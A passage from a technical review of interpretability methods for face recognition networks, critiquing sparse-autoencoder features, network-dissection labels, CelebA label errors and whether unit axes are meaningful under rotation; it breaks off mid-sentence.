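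At a stricter threshold of 0.4, the move would make the system reject every pair whose cosine had been between 0.40 and 0.57. Systems that operate at an FMR of one in a million need a much higher threshold than one set at 1%, and difficult photographs produce lower cosines even before the move. The LFW rates also rest on few errors. They appear to come from the benchmark's standard 3,000 same-person pairs, in which case the ViT wrongly rejected seven pairs before the move and 22 after the worst one, so only 15 additional pairs more than tripled the number of errors.

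The small increase also doesn't show that the features are separate from identity, because any direction at right angles to the templates, even a meaningless one, would shrink the cosine by the same factor. Comparing the sparse features with random directions would show whether the features do less damage.

Moving templates could also cause false matches, but Todorov and colleagues report only the FNMR after the move. If someone adds the same feature to the templates of two strangers with $\alpha = 1$, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5, provided the feature's direction is at right angles to both templates. A system with a threshold of 0.4 would then accept them as the same person. Moving only one template can also create a false match if the other person already has a lot of the feature.

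### What the rebuilt template leaves out

The rebuilt templates have cosines of 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, which is low for a method that is supposed to break a template into its parts. Todorov and colleagues describe the rebuilding error of 0.0006 to 0.0008 as low, but this is the average per coordinate. Summed over all 512 coordinates, the error is 31% to 41% of the template's squared length. They accept this loss because they use the autoencoder as a dictionary to search, not as a replacement for the template.

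The autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't affect the moved templates, because Stevens and colleagues add it back when they change a feature. This is equivalent to moving the original activations along that feature's direction, as Todorov and colleagues do before they restore the length.

SCOUT describes a template with few features but fails to capture about a third of it or more, while FaceMINT captures almost all of it but needs hundreds of active features, most of them unnamed. Neither result shows that a whole template is a short list of nameable concepts.

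### Dependence on CLIP and the decoder

SCOUT uses CLIP both to select features and to score the altered faces. Using separate phrases protects against a lucky choice of words, but not against CLIP's own errors. If CLIP tends to score elderly men as bald, that error will affect both stages. Human raters, or a classifier trained separately on labelled faces, would be a more independent check.

CLIP also has only the decoder's images as input. For most experiments, Todorov and colleagues used a decoder that Križaj, Plesh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Deep Face Decoder*. Any decoder must fill in details that the template doesn't specify, and it learns how from its training photographs. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) gives an example in which moving a template towards greater age made glasses appear, which the paper attributes to a bias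 in the decoder's training data. Someone who saw only the pictures might have labelled the direction "glasses".

Todorov and colleagues therefore repeated their test of four other concepts with Arc2Face, a different kind of decoder. CLIP's scores rose with both decoders, though by different amounts. This makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of one decoder, but two decoders trained on similar photographs could share a bias. A classifier that predicts baldness directly from templates could check the moved template without generating an image.

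The decoder also matters for the comparison with image-editing tools. At its strongest, SCOUT raised CLIP's score for baldness by 0.92, while the edited template kept a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the original. StyleCLIP, an image editor, raised the score by 0.96, but its cosine similarity was only 0.49. The researchers got the 0.49 by passing StyleCLIP's pictures back through the recognition network, whereas the 0.91 compares two templates directly and mostly reflects how far SCOUT moved the template. Passing SCOUT's decoded pictures through the network too would show whether the network still recognises the person.

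### Sparse autoencoders against random ones

There are also doubts about sparse autoencoders outside face recognition. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could find them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7 to 9%, although they explained 71% of the variance. One of those three was BatchTopK, which SCOUT uses.

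The autoencoders mainly found the most common features and missed the rare ones. This matters for FaceMINT, whose named features are active for at most one photograph in 1,000. The image edits show that these features do respond to beards and caps, but a feature can respond to beards without having the same direction that the network uses for them.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on language models, where nobody knows the true features. These are their results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Higher is better for every score.

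| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Changing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, trained directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose directions stayed close to their random starting values. A feature's strongest examples can therefore look coherent even when training has hardly changed its direction.

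Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which is fair for some of these scores but too strong for others. The baseline that comes closest overall is only partly random, because its encoder trains freely and its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees. With truly random directions, the scores for explained variance and for changing facts fall well below the trained autoencoder's. They present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

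In a brief comparison of images by eye for trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, some trained features showed clearer concepts at two of the four layers, but many at the other two were ambiguous. No published study appears to have run this comparison on a face recognition network.

The test would be quick, since Todorov and colleagues report that training one of their autoencoders takes about 20 minutes and testing a concept takes less than five. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to any given concept would have a cosine of only about 0.17 with it. A random dictionary would therefore probably fail the 80% rule for a rare concept such as baldness, though it might pass for common ones. The 512 original template units should go through the same procedure. Rot and colleagues state that none of these units is interpretable by default, but they argue this from superposition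 and don't report a naming test.

Todorov and colleagues report an average absolute cosine of between 0.045 and 0.058 between their feature directions. They take this to mean that the features are diverse, and offer it as a sign of quality. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average 0.035, so this measure would not distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit false discoveries. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier then receives both, and a feature counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it clearly more than on its copy. The number of copies that the classifier relies on clearly more than their originals gives an estimate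 of how many discoveries are due to chance.

Enkhbayar tested whether 512 features of a small language model were connected with the sentiment of film reviews, and kept 129 at a target of 10% false discoveries. The other 75% could still carry relevant signal, because a feature can fail the test when there are too few data to confirm it or when a similar feature takes its place in the classifier. His conclusion that they carry none therefore doesn't follow. The result also comes from only one task and one model. But the method could suit faces, where beards, age and gender occur together, because it tests whether a feature adds anything to the features correlated with it.

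### Directions without a sparse autoencoder

In *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024) introduced three techniques for finding nameable directions without a sparse autoencoder. The first changes the photographs by blending facial regions, then applies principal component analysis. If two versions of a face differ only in the nose, any difference between their templates must come from the nose or from traces left by the blending. The other two techniques use attribute labels for pose, lighting and expression.

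Plesh and colleagues show nose directions for three networks, including a ResNet trained with the ArcFace loss. Each network has several, corresponding to different principal components, so "nose" refers to a small group of directions. The ordinary shape of the nose is also poorly suited to superposition, because every face has a nose.

*Latent Feature Alignment* (2025) points out that this approach relies on annotated attributes and blended images. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance what to look for and would not find an unexpected feature, such as one for caricatures. But the name comes from the blended region or the label, so the researcher doesn't have to guess it from the images that produce the strongest responses.

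These directions are evidence that people can name some directions in a template, and this evidence doesn't depend on assuming superposition or a sparse code. They don't show whether the features a sparse autoencoder learns are the ones the network uses.

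## Whether a label names what a unit responds to

Facial attributes tend to occur together, so a unit or a sparse feature can match "rosy cheeks" when it responds to apparent sex, makeup or a smile. The dictionary's masks and labels also contain errors, which can cause wrong matches or missed ones.

### A unit that responds only to apparent sex

Suppose a dictionary has photographs of 500 women and 500 men, and a unit responds to every woman and to no man. The table shows how well the unit would seem to detect three other concepts. The counts are invented, except for the share of women among faces with lipstick, which *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* reports as 99%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faces with the concept and the accuracy on faces without it, so chance is 50%.

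| Concept | Women with it | Men with it | Unit responds when concept is present | Unit responds when concept is absent | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 396 | 4 | 99% | 17% | 91% |
| No Beard | 500 | 300 | 62.5% | 0% | 81% |
| Rosy Cheeks | 57 | 3 | 95% | 47% | 74% |

Comparing people of the same sex shows that rosy cheeks make no difference to the unit's response. It responds to all the women, 57 with rosy cheeks and 443 without, and to none of the men. A detector for rosy cheeks would respond only to the 57 women and three men who have them. The last row, read alone, would wrongly suggest that the unit favours rosy cheeks.

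Matching needs photographs of rare combinations. Three men with rosy cheeks are too few to show whether a unit responds to rosy cheeks on anyone or only to blusher on women. Matching also controls only for the factors the researcher matched on. Women with rosy cheeks may wear more makeup or smile more often than other women, and matching on those factors too leaves fewer photographs to compare. When suitable photographs are scarce, researchers can edit existing ones instead, as Rot and colleagues did with beards and caps.

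The hierarchical procedure of Teotia and colleagues includes no such comparison. It assesses "female" in Stage I and "Rosy Cheeks" in Stage III, so a unit can receive both labels. The unit in the example would be labelled "female", and could also be labelled "Rosy Cheeks" if it responded around the cheeks. Its average response in Stage III is proportional to the share of women among the photographs with a concept, which is 0.95 for "Rosy Cheeks" and 0.625 for "No Beard". "Rosy Cheeks" would therefore score higher than "No Beard" before the scaling by IoU, although rosy cheeks have no effect on the unit.

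Unit 142 of the gender network may respond to gender rather than to the concepts used to label it. Before scaling, its score for "Rosy Cheeks" was about 2.1 times its score for "5 o'Clock Shadow". If most of the "Rosy Cheeks" photographs show women and most of the "5 o'Clock Shadow" photographs show men, a unit that responds more strongly to women could produce this ratio if its activations and ranks were each about 45% higher for women. Such a unit would be unsurprising in a network that learned to tell men from women. Comparing the unit's responses to women with and without rosy cheeks, and to men with and without stubble, would show whether either label is right.

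The choice of score also affects which wrong label a unit gets. For a unit that responds to women, "Wearing Lipstick" is too specific and "No Beard" too generic. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested whether 18 scores favour labels that are too specific or too generic. It randomly removed half of a concept's labels, or added as many false labels as there were true ones, and checked whether the score fell. Five scores passed, including IoU and correlation. With half the labels missing, balanced accuracy, calculated as in the table, fell for only 64% of units. The share of images with the concept that activate the unit, which the paper calls precision, fell for only 46%. Stage III's average is a graded version of this share, so it probably also favours concepts that are too specific.

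If IoU is calculated from whole photographs instead of pixels, the unit scores 1.00 for "female", 0.79 for "Wearing Lipstick", 0.63 for "No Beard" and 0.11 for "Rosy Cheeks". The label with the highest IoU is therefore the right one, but only if "female" is one of the candidates.

### Errors in the masks

The Face Dictionary's elliptical masks nearly coincide for concepts in the same region. Suppose the masks for two cheek concepts cover 4,000 pixels each and share 3,600. A unit marks 1,000 pixels, all inside the first mask and 900 of them inside the second. Its IoU is 0.25 for the first concept and 0.22 for the second. The placement of the ellipses alone gives the first concept an advantage of about 14% in Stage III.

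Large regions have an advantage in IoU because activation maps are coarse. On a map of 7 by 7 positions, one position covers about 2% of the picture, and enlarging the map spreads a strong response over several positions. Suppose a unit marks 3,000 pixels. If they cover all of a 1,000-pixel nose, the IoU is 0.33. If they cover only 2,400 pixels of a 3,000-pixel cheek area, the IoU is 0.67, twice as high. This effect could explain why Teotia and colleagues found so many cheek units and so few nose units.

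### Errors in the labels

The Face Dictionary's action units come from EmotioNet, which has a million images. *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017) reports that an algorithm labelled 950,000 of them with about 81% accuracy, and calls these labels unreliable. People coded the other 50,000. Teotia and colleagues don't state which images they used.

An algorithm with 81% accuracy can still give mostly wrong examples of a rare action unit. Suppose an action unit is active in 100 of 1,000 faces, and the algorithm is right 81% of the time whether or not the action unit is active. It would correctly label 81 of the 100 faces with the movement, but would also give the label to 171 of the 900 faces without it. About two thirds of the dictionary's examples of that action unit would be wrong.

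Another detector, OpenFace, agrees with experts more closely on AU-12, the lip corner puller, than on AU-6, the cheek raiser. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compares its output with expert codes for 24,600 EmotioNet images and reports an accuracy of about 89% for AU-12 and 86% for AU-6. The gap is much larger in the F1 scores, which exclude faces that both the detector and the experts judge negative. F1 is between 0.83 and 0.87 for AU-12 and about 0.6 for AU-6. These scores correspond to an IoU, or overlap between the detector's positive faces and the experts', of about 0.74 for AU-12 and 0.43 for AU-6. AU-6 is one of the concepts that compete with "Rosy Cheeks" for units in the cheek region.

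The facial attributes come from CelebA, whose makers say only that a professional company labelled the photographs. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* audited these labels in three ways. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 photographs. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces and counted how often CelebA's own labels contradicted each other. They expressed this as a share of the contradictions expected from random labelling, so that 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance. Finally, for the 12 attributes on which the annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, they checked at least 500 photographs with each label value. These are the results for some of the attributes in the Face Dictionary:

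| Attribute | Annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 | Inconsistency between duplicates | Wrong when CelebA says "true" | Wrong when CelebA says "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 0.136 | | |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 0.425 | | |
| Bags Under Eyes | 284 | 0.230 | | |
| Rosy Cheeks | 217 | 0.293 | | |
| 5 o'Clock Shadow | 110 | 0.149 | | |
| No Beard | 34 | 0.077 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 0.070 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
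| Goatee | 16 | 0.130 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 0.022 | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The annotators disagreed about rosy cheeks on 217 photographs. If each had picked 12% of the photographs at random, they would have disagreed on about 211. The audit doesn't give the share each annotator picked, so their agreement may have been better than chance, but the label is clearly a weak basis for naming a unit.

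For high cheekbones, the two auditors did no better than chance, but CelebA's labels agree fairly well between duplicates. CelebA's annotators must therefore have followed a consistent rule that the auditors didn't share. That rule may partly have been about smiling, because smiling lifts the cheeks and Park and He found that CelebA's labels for smiling and high cheekbones tend to go together. A unit that matches the high-cheekbones label well may respond to something other than cheekbones.

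Stage III averages over photographs that carry a label, so errors in the "true" column affect it most. The "No Beard" labels in that column are reliable, but over half of the "Goatee" labels are wrong, so even a perfect goatee detector with perfect masks could not have an IoU above about 0.43. Random errors like these mostly prevent units from getting correct labels, while systematic errors can also give units wrong labels, for example if annotators regularly called short stubble a goatee.

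An earlier check, *MAAD-Face* (2020), had evaluators label 50 positive and 50 negative photographs for each attribute and rated CelebA's labels below its own. According to the later audit, most of the errors this check found were among the positives. The table shows the same pattern if one counts "No Beard: false" as a claim that there is a beard, except for open mouths, which CelebA's annotators often missed.

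The auditors then corrected the labels for an open mouth, checking 60,858 photographs by hand, and trained four kinds of classifier on each version. Classifiers were about 94% accurate when trained and tested on the original labels, and about 95% on the corrected ones. Accuracy fell to 85 to 86% when they were trained on one version and tested on the other, so the classifiers learned different things from two versions of the same label. For one classifier, average heat maps focused on the mouth after training with the corrected labels but showed no clear focus on it after training with the original ones.

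### Tying glasses to sex

Teotia and colleagues tested their procedure by building biases into training data for gender classification. In the first experiment, they made six training sets in which $P\%$ of the men and $(100 - P)\%$ of the women wore glasses, with $P$ ranging from 50 to 100. Wearing glasses was unrelated to sex at $P = 50$ and predicted it perfectly at $P = 100$. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and dissected its second-to-last convolutional layer.

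The network trained at 100% had more than three times as many "Eyeglasses" units as the balanced one, but the networks trained on data with intermediate levels of bias had about as many as the balanced one. As the bias increased, units assigned to the eye region as a whole became more common and those assigned to the cheeks became less common. Teotia and colleagues also displayed the 50 photographs of each sex that produced the strongest activations. As the bias rose, more of the men in these photographs wore glasses and fewer of the women did.

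The flat count in the middle is surprising because glasses were already a very useful clue to gender there. Guessing "man" for everyone with glasses and "woman" for everyone else is right $P$% of the time. If the six levels were evenly spaced, one of them was 90%, where this guess would do about as well as the gender network that Teotia and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs. Poor labels are unlikely to explain the flat count, since people label glasses more consistently than any other attribute in CelebA. Teotia and colleagues infer that units may distinguish regions of the face more than individual concepts.

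Alternatively, many of the additional eye-region units may have responded to glasses but received a different label. "Narrow Eyes", "Bushy Eyebrows" and several action units are also candidate labels for that region, and their masks overlap. One could test this by adding glasses to photographs and measuring how every eye-region unit responds. If the activations changed, the units would be glasses detectors labelled with the wrong concept. If they didn't, the inference of Teotia and colleagues would be right. Either result would be a reason to trust the region more than the concept name. It would also help to train several networks at each level, since Teotia and colleagues don't report how much the counts vary between training runs.

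The result means that a normal number of "Eyeglasses" units is no evidence that a network ignores glasses. The count changed only when the bias was total, and biases in real data rarely are.

### Tying greyscale to sex

In the second experiment, which used a property of the whole picture, Teotia and colleagues turned $P$% of the men's photographs and $100 - P$% of the women's to greyscale, again with six levels of $P$ from 50 to 100. They then used Stage I on a separate set of test images to compare each unit's responses to colour and greyscale, in one layer from each of the network's four blocks. These layers had 64, 128, 256 and 512 units.

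In the balanced network, most units had nearly equal shares for colour and greyscale. As the bias grew, more units leaned clearly towards one or the other, and at 100% nearly all leaned strongly, even in the early layers. The number of units above the 0.55 cut-off rose steadily in the third layer but fluctuated in the other three before rising steeply at the end. The last layer had the largest percentage of leaning units at every level of bias, including 50%, where colour was not linked to sex in the training data.

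This experiment supports the procedure better than the glasses experiment does. The researchers created the greyscale images themselves, so the labels contain no errors, and Stage I needs no masks. But they don't report whether men and women were equally often in greyscale in the test images. If the test images had the same bias as the training data, a unit that responds only to men would count as a greyscale unit. Testing every photograph in both colour and greyscale would rule this out.

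### Controls that are missing

Teotia and colleagues kept the smile network's training images out of the dictionary, but they don't report assigning labels with one set of dictionary images and checking them with another, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends. That check would show how many labels still hold for different photographs. Labels that barely pass the cut-off, like "5 o'Clock Shadow" for unit 142, would be the most likely to fail it.

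Zhou and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they dissected, but the same control is missing for faces. That control would show how many labels appear without training. An untrained unit might respond to brightness, for example, and so favour "bright" skin tone without having learned anything about skin.

Teotia and colleagues also do not report shuffling the dictionary's labels. When attributes are correlated, the method of shuffling matters. Shuffling "Rosy Cheeks" across all 1,000 photographs in the earlier example would lower the sex unit's balanced accuracy from 74% to about 50%, so the original match would look real. Shuffling the labels separately among the women and among the men would still leave 57 women and three men with the label, so the sex unit would still score 74%. A true detector for rosy cheeks would fall from 100% to about 53%. A score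 that does not fall under the separate shuffle must therefore come from sex.

People can also check labels, but the usual way of asking them would miss this problem. Zhou and colleagues showed raters fifteen images that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For a unit that responds to women, raters would accept "No Beard", because none of the fifteen faces would have a beard. To see that the label is wrong, they would also need to see clean-shaven men who leave the unit inactive.

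### Combining concepts

A fixed dictionary of single names cannot describe a unit that responds to women's cheeks. Compositional labelling, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, builds such descriptions by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". It scores each formula by IoU, as Network Dissection does for single concepts. The mask for "female and left cheek" would cover only the left cheeks in photographs of women. This formula could then compete directly with "Rosy Cheeks" as a label, which "female" alone cannot do in the hierarchical procedure.

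The number of formulas grows quickly with the size of the dictionary, so researchers usually use beam search, which builds formulas step by step and keeps only the best few at each step. It can miss a good formula whose parts score poorly on their own. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU under the usual restrictions. They found that when concepts overlapped, as facial concepts nearly always do, 10 to 40% of the labels from beam search were not the best available. The Face Dictionary is small enough for an exact search, since 50 concepts and three ways of joining them give about 1.07 million formulas of up to three concepts.

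The formula with the highest IoU can still be the wrong description. Suppose the earlier dictionary had no label for sex, and 24 of the 57 women with rosy cheeks wore no lipstick. If no man had both attributes, "Wearing Lipstick or Rosy Cheeks" would have an IoU of 0.83 with the unit that responds to women, compared with 0.79 for lipstick alone. The longer label scores better only because it is a better proxy for "female". With a million formulas, some will also fit by chance, so it is more important to check them on new photographs.

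Wang, Lee and Qi, in *HINT*, add broader categories instead of formulas. They arrange words in a hierarchy, with "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal", and estimate how much each unit contributes to recognising each level. This can help when a name is too specific, but concepts can still be confused. Their classifier for "bird" also responded to the wheels of a car, because the two concepts shared units. Facial attributes also don't form such a hierarchy. Lipstick, for example, usually goes with being a woman without being a subcategory of it.

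### Names from an open vocabulary

Other methods take names from much larger lists or from a language model. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) combines this approach with formulas by using segmentation models to draw the masks, so a researcher can add a concept without outlining it by hand. It is still difficult to check whether the names are right.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested labels for units in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the named concept across all images, including those with weak activations. The automated test used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to determine which images showed the concept. For the five best methods that give a single name, people then judged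 images for 100 random units from each network. The last column averages the human results over both networks and two ways of combining the ratings, one of which also uses SigLIP.

| Method | Where the names come from | ResNet-50, automated | Transformer, automated | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.12 | 0.03 | |
| Compositional, up to three concepts | Broden | 0.14 | 0.05 | |
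| INVERT | ImageNet categories | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | language model | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | language model that runs experiments | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | list of concepts, matched by CLIP | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | list of concepts, matched by SigLIP | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Even at the best human result, 0.19, the label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. The scores are low partly because a yes-or-no label can't follow every change in a graded activation, and partly because the raters made errors in about 13% of their judgements. Network Dissection was also at a disadvantage because Broden lacks the animal species that matter in ImageNet and the transformer layer didn't have the activation maps it needs. But the low scores across all methods suggest that a single name usually describes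 only a small part of what a unit responds to.

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it fits a unit's whole range of activations. The methods based on language models concentrate on the strongest activations and often give names that are too specific. Network Dissection also uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so facial labels may be too specific as well.

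Two methods from 2026 reportedly produce better labels than earlier ones. One of them, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), proposes a name and then checks whether the concept activates the unit. It outperformed six other methods, including Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The check is useful, but a unit that responds to women would pass the check for lipstick, since it responds to 99% of the faces with lipstick in the example. Ruling out that name would also require testing the unit on women without lipstick.

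*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine names over several rounds and compares the results with names from other methods. The names are scored with a test that generates pictures for each one and measures, as an AUC, how reliably they activate the unit more than other pictures do. For one unit, "elk" from CLIP-Dissect scores 0.76 and "antelope" from INVERT scores 0.78. For another, "handset" scores 0.98 and "telephone" scores 0.96. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that tests with generated pictures favour names that are too specific.

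For faces, such a test would also bring back the problem of correlated attributes. Pictures generated for "a person wearing lipstick" would probably show mostly women, so a unit that responds to women would score highly for lipstick. SCOUT's opposing phrases for a concept don't hold the person's sex constant either. Generating women and men separately, each with and without lipstick, would allow the effect of lipstick to be compared within each sex.

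## Whether a unit's own axis is special

Even if a unit's label is correct, researchers still need a reason to label units rather than other directions in the layer's space. A concept such as glasses could lie along any direction, and very few directions are unit axes. If nothing in training aligns concepts with the axes, a unit that matches a concept well does so by chance. Whether the axes are special depends on how the network uses a layer's values, so it can differ between the template and the layers before it.

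### Rotating the template

A rotation of the template space is a matrix $Q$ that satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. It turns every vector about the origin and keeps all lengths and angles. For any two templates $x$ and $y$,

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\,y = x^\top y = x\cdot y$$

Setting $y = x$ shows that lengths stay the same too. So if the software rotates all its templates by the same matrix, every cosine stays the same, and so does every decision to accept or reject a pair.

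Training is equally insensitive to rotation. The loss of Deng and colleagues depends on a template only through its angles to the centres of the people in the training set. If $Q$ rotates both the templates and the centres, these angles and the loss stay the same. A triplet loss depends only on distances between templates, so it stays the same when $Q$ rotates the templates.

Suppose a template has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a face with glasses and −1 for a face without, and the second does the same for a beard. A rotation by 45 degrees turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $((x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2},\ (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2})$:

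| Face | Original template | Rotated template |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and beard | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Glasses only | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Beard only | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Before the rotation, "glasses" is a correct label for the first coordinate and "beard" for the second. Afterwards, the first coordinate is 0 both for a face with glasses and a beard and for a face with neither, and the second is 0 for any face with exactly one of them. No threshold on either coordinate then separates the faces with glasses from the faces without. Yet the cosine between "glasses only" and "beard only" is −1 in both columns, and the cosine between "glasses only" and "glasses and beard" is 0 in both. A labelling procedure would find two perfect detectors in the original network and none in the rotated one, although the two networks match faces identically.

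A network can output the rotated templates without any change to its architecture. If its last fully connected layer computes $Ah + b$, a layer of the same shape can compute $QAh + Qb$, where $Q$ is the rotation. Deng and colleagues follow this layer with batch normalisation, which standardises each coordinate separately and can then rescale and shift it. If training sets the scale and shift, the network can still output the rotated templates. If the scale were fixed, every coordinate would have to vary by the same amount, which would rule out some rotations but wouldn't give any coordinate a meaning.

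The way training updates the weights could still favour some axes. Plain gradient descent does not, because rotating the last layer's starting weights rotates every later step in the same way. Batch normalisation breaks this symmetry, as do optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately and may favour the unit axes to some extent.

### Ten networks compared

If training does not fix the axes, two networks could learn the same arrangement of faces and still have unrelated coordinates. In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) tested how close the templates of real networks come to differing only by a rotation. They ran the same 11,856 images from the IJB-C benchmark through ten convolutional networks that differed in architecture, training data or loss. For each pair of networks, they calculated the rotation that brought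 one network's templates closest to the other's. They then compared rotated templates from the first network with unrotated templates from the second, using the benchmark's 457,519 verification images.

At a false match rate of 1%, the average false non-match rate was about 4% when both templates came from the same network and 9% when one came from another network and had been rotated. It was 5% with an unrestricted linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it. A rotation accounts for most of the difference between these networks' templates, although matching across networks this way misses more than twice as many true matches as matching within one network. This agreement is more surprising than it would be between networks trained on the same object categories, because several of these networks learned from different sets of people.

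This doesn't prove that the coordinates are arbitrary, because reordering them is also a rotation, apart from a possible change of sign. If every network had a "glasses" coordinate, each in a different place in the list, a rotation would match the networks just as well. Inspecting the fitted matrices could show whether they are reorderings. The matrix for a reordering has a single 1 or −1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, while each row of a random rotation has 512 entries with a typical size of 0.04. Parde and colleagues found unit axes spread evenly over the principal components of one template, which suggests that the coordinates have no special role there.

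An older network can also fix the coordinates of a newer one. Schroff and colleagues produced templates from a newer network that software could compare directly with those from an older one. Comparing templates across the two networks was more accurate than using the older network alone.

### Inside the network

Many of the layers before the template apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero one unit at a time. Rotating the coordinates changes what a ReLU removes, as the four faces in the table show. In the original coordinates, a ReLU turns "beard only" into (0, 1) and "neither" into (0, 0), so they remain distinct. In the rotated coordinates, both become (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference.

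Rotating the values that enter a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. Reordering the units, or doubling one unit's values and halving them in the next layer, preserves the computation, but neither change affects which photographs activate a unit most. Unlike the template's coordinates, the unit axes of such a layer are part of the computation.

A ReLU lets a unit stay at zero whenever a feature is absent, which suits features such as hats and glasses. This fits the strong results for single coordinates of DeepID2+, whose final vector passes through a ReLU. But a ReLU works just as well on a unit that responds to an odd mixture of features, so it doesn't make the axes nameable.

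Batch normalisation also acts on one unit at a time inside the network, but it seems to make concepts less likely to line up with the unit axes. Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to classify scenes. The version with batch normalisation had considerably fewer concept detectors than the standard one, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). Their intuition is that evening out the scales of the units makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

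Their result matters for face recognition because its ResNet backbones use batch normalisation. Batch normalisation doesn't remove all detectors, since a ResNet detected more distinct concepts than any other architecture they tried. However, a ResNet's last layer is also much wider than AlexNet's. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG had the most concepts per unit.

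### Rotating a layer of a scene network

Bau and colleagues directly tested whether concept detectors depend on the unit axes. Researchers had earlier claimed that random combinations of units are as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, rotating a layer's axes should leave the number of detectors about the same.

They used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which has 256 channels. They drew a random rotation and used it at every position of the maps to replace the 256 values with 256 mixtures of them. They then ran Network Dissection on the mixtures as if they were units. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer different concepts. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of concepts fell in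 both, but further in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

The rotation need not reduce accuracy, because the next layer begins with a weighted sum and can undo it. If the original network computes $g(f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the layer's output, a network that computes $g(Q^\top r)$ from the rotated output $r = Qf(x)$ gives the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked that training can find such a solution. They froze the lower layers of a scene network with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one.

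This is good evidence that the unit axes of a convolutional layer are better places to look for concepts than random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, a random direction gives a typical unit a weight of about 0.06, and its largest weight is usually only about 0.19, so even if one unit were a perfect "house" detector, the other 255 would mostly determine the result. The test doesn't show whether directions learned for the purpose would do better than the units, as supporters of sparse features expect.

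Zhou and colleagues also compared the best single units for five concepts with the best mixtures from a rotated layer. The unit was visibly better for most concepts. The images that most strongly activated the "head" mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dictionary was lower than the unit's. Someone who saw only those images could have mistaken the mixture for a head detector.

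None of these networks was trained to recognise faces, so the result may not fully carry over to face recognition networks. Alignment puts the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in every crop, so a random mixture of channels could respond most strongly around the eyes in many faces and overlap with the masks for that region. Rotation might then reduce the number of labelled regions by less than 80%, even if labels for particular concepts disappeared. A useful version of the test would rotate both a late convolutional layer and the template of the same face network. If the argument from ReLU is right, rotation should make labels scarcer in the convolutional layer but not in the template.

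### Training that separates factors

Single units can also match single neurons in a brain. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, reported this for a beta-VAE, a network that learns to rebuild pictures and not to recognise people. An encoder turns each photograph $x$ into at most 50 numbers $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from them. Training maximises

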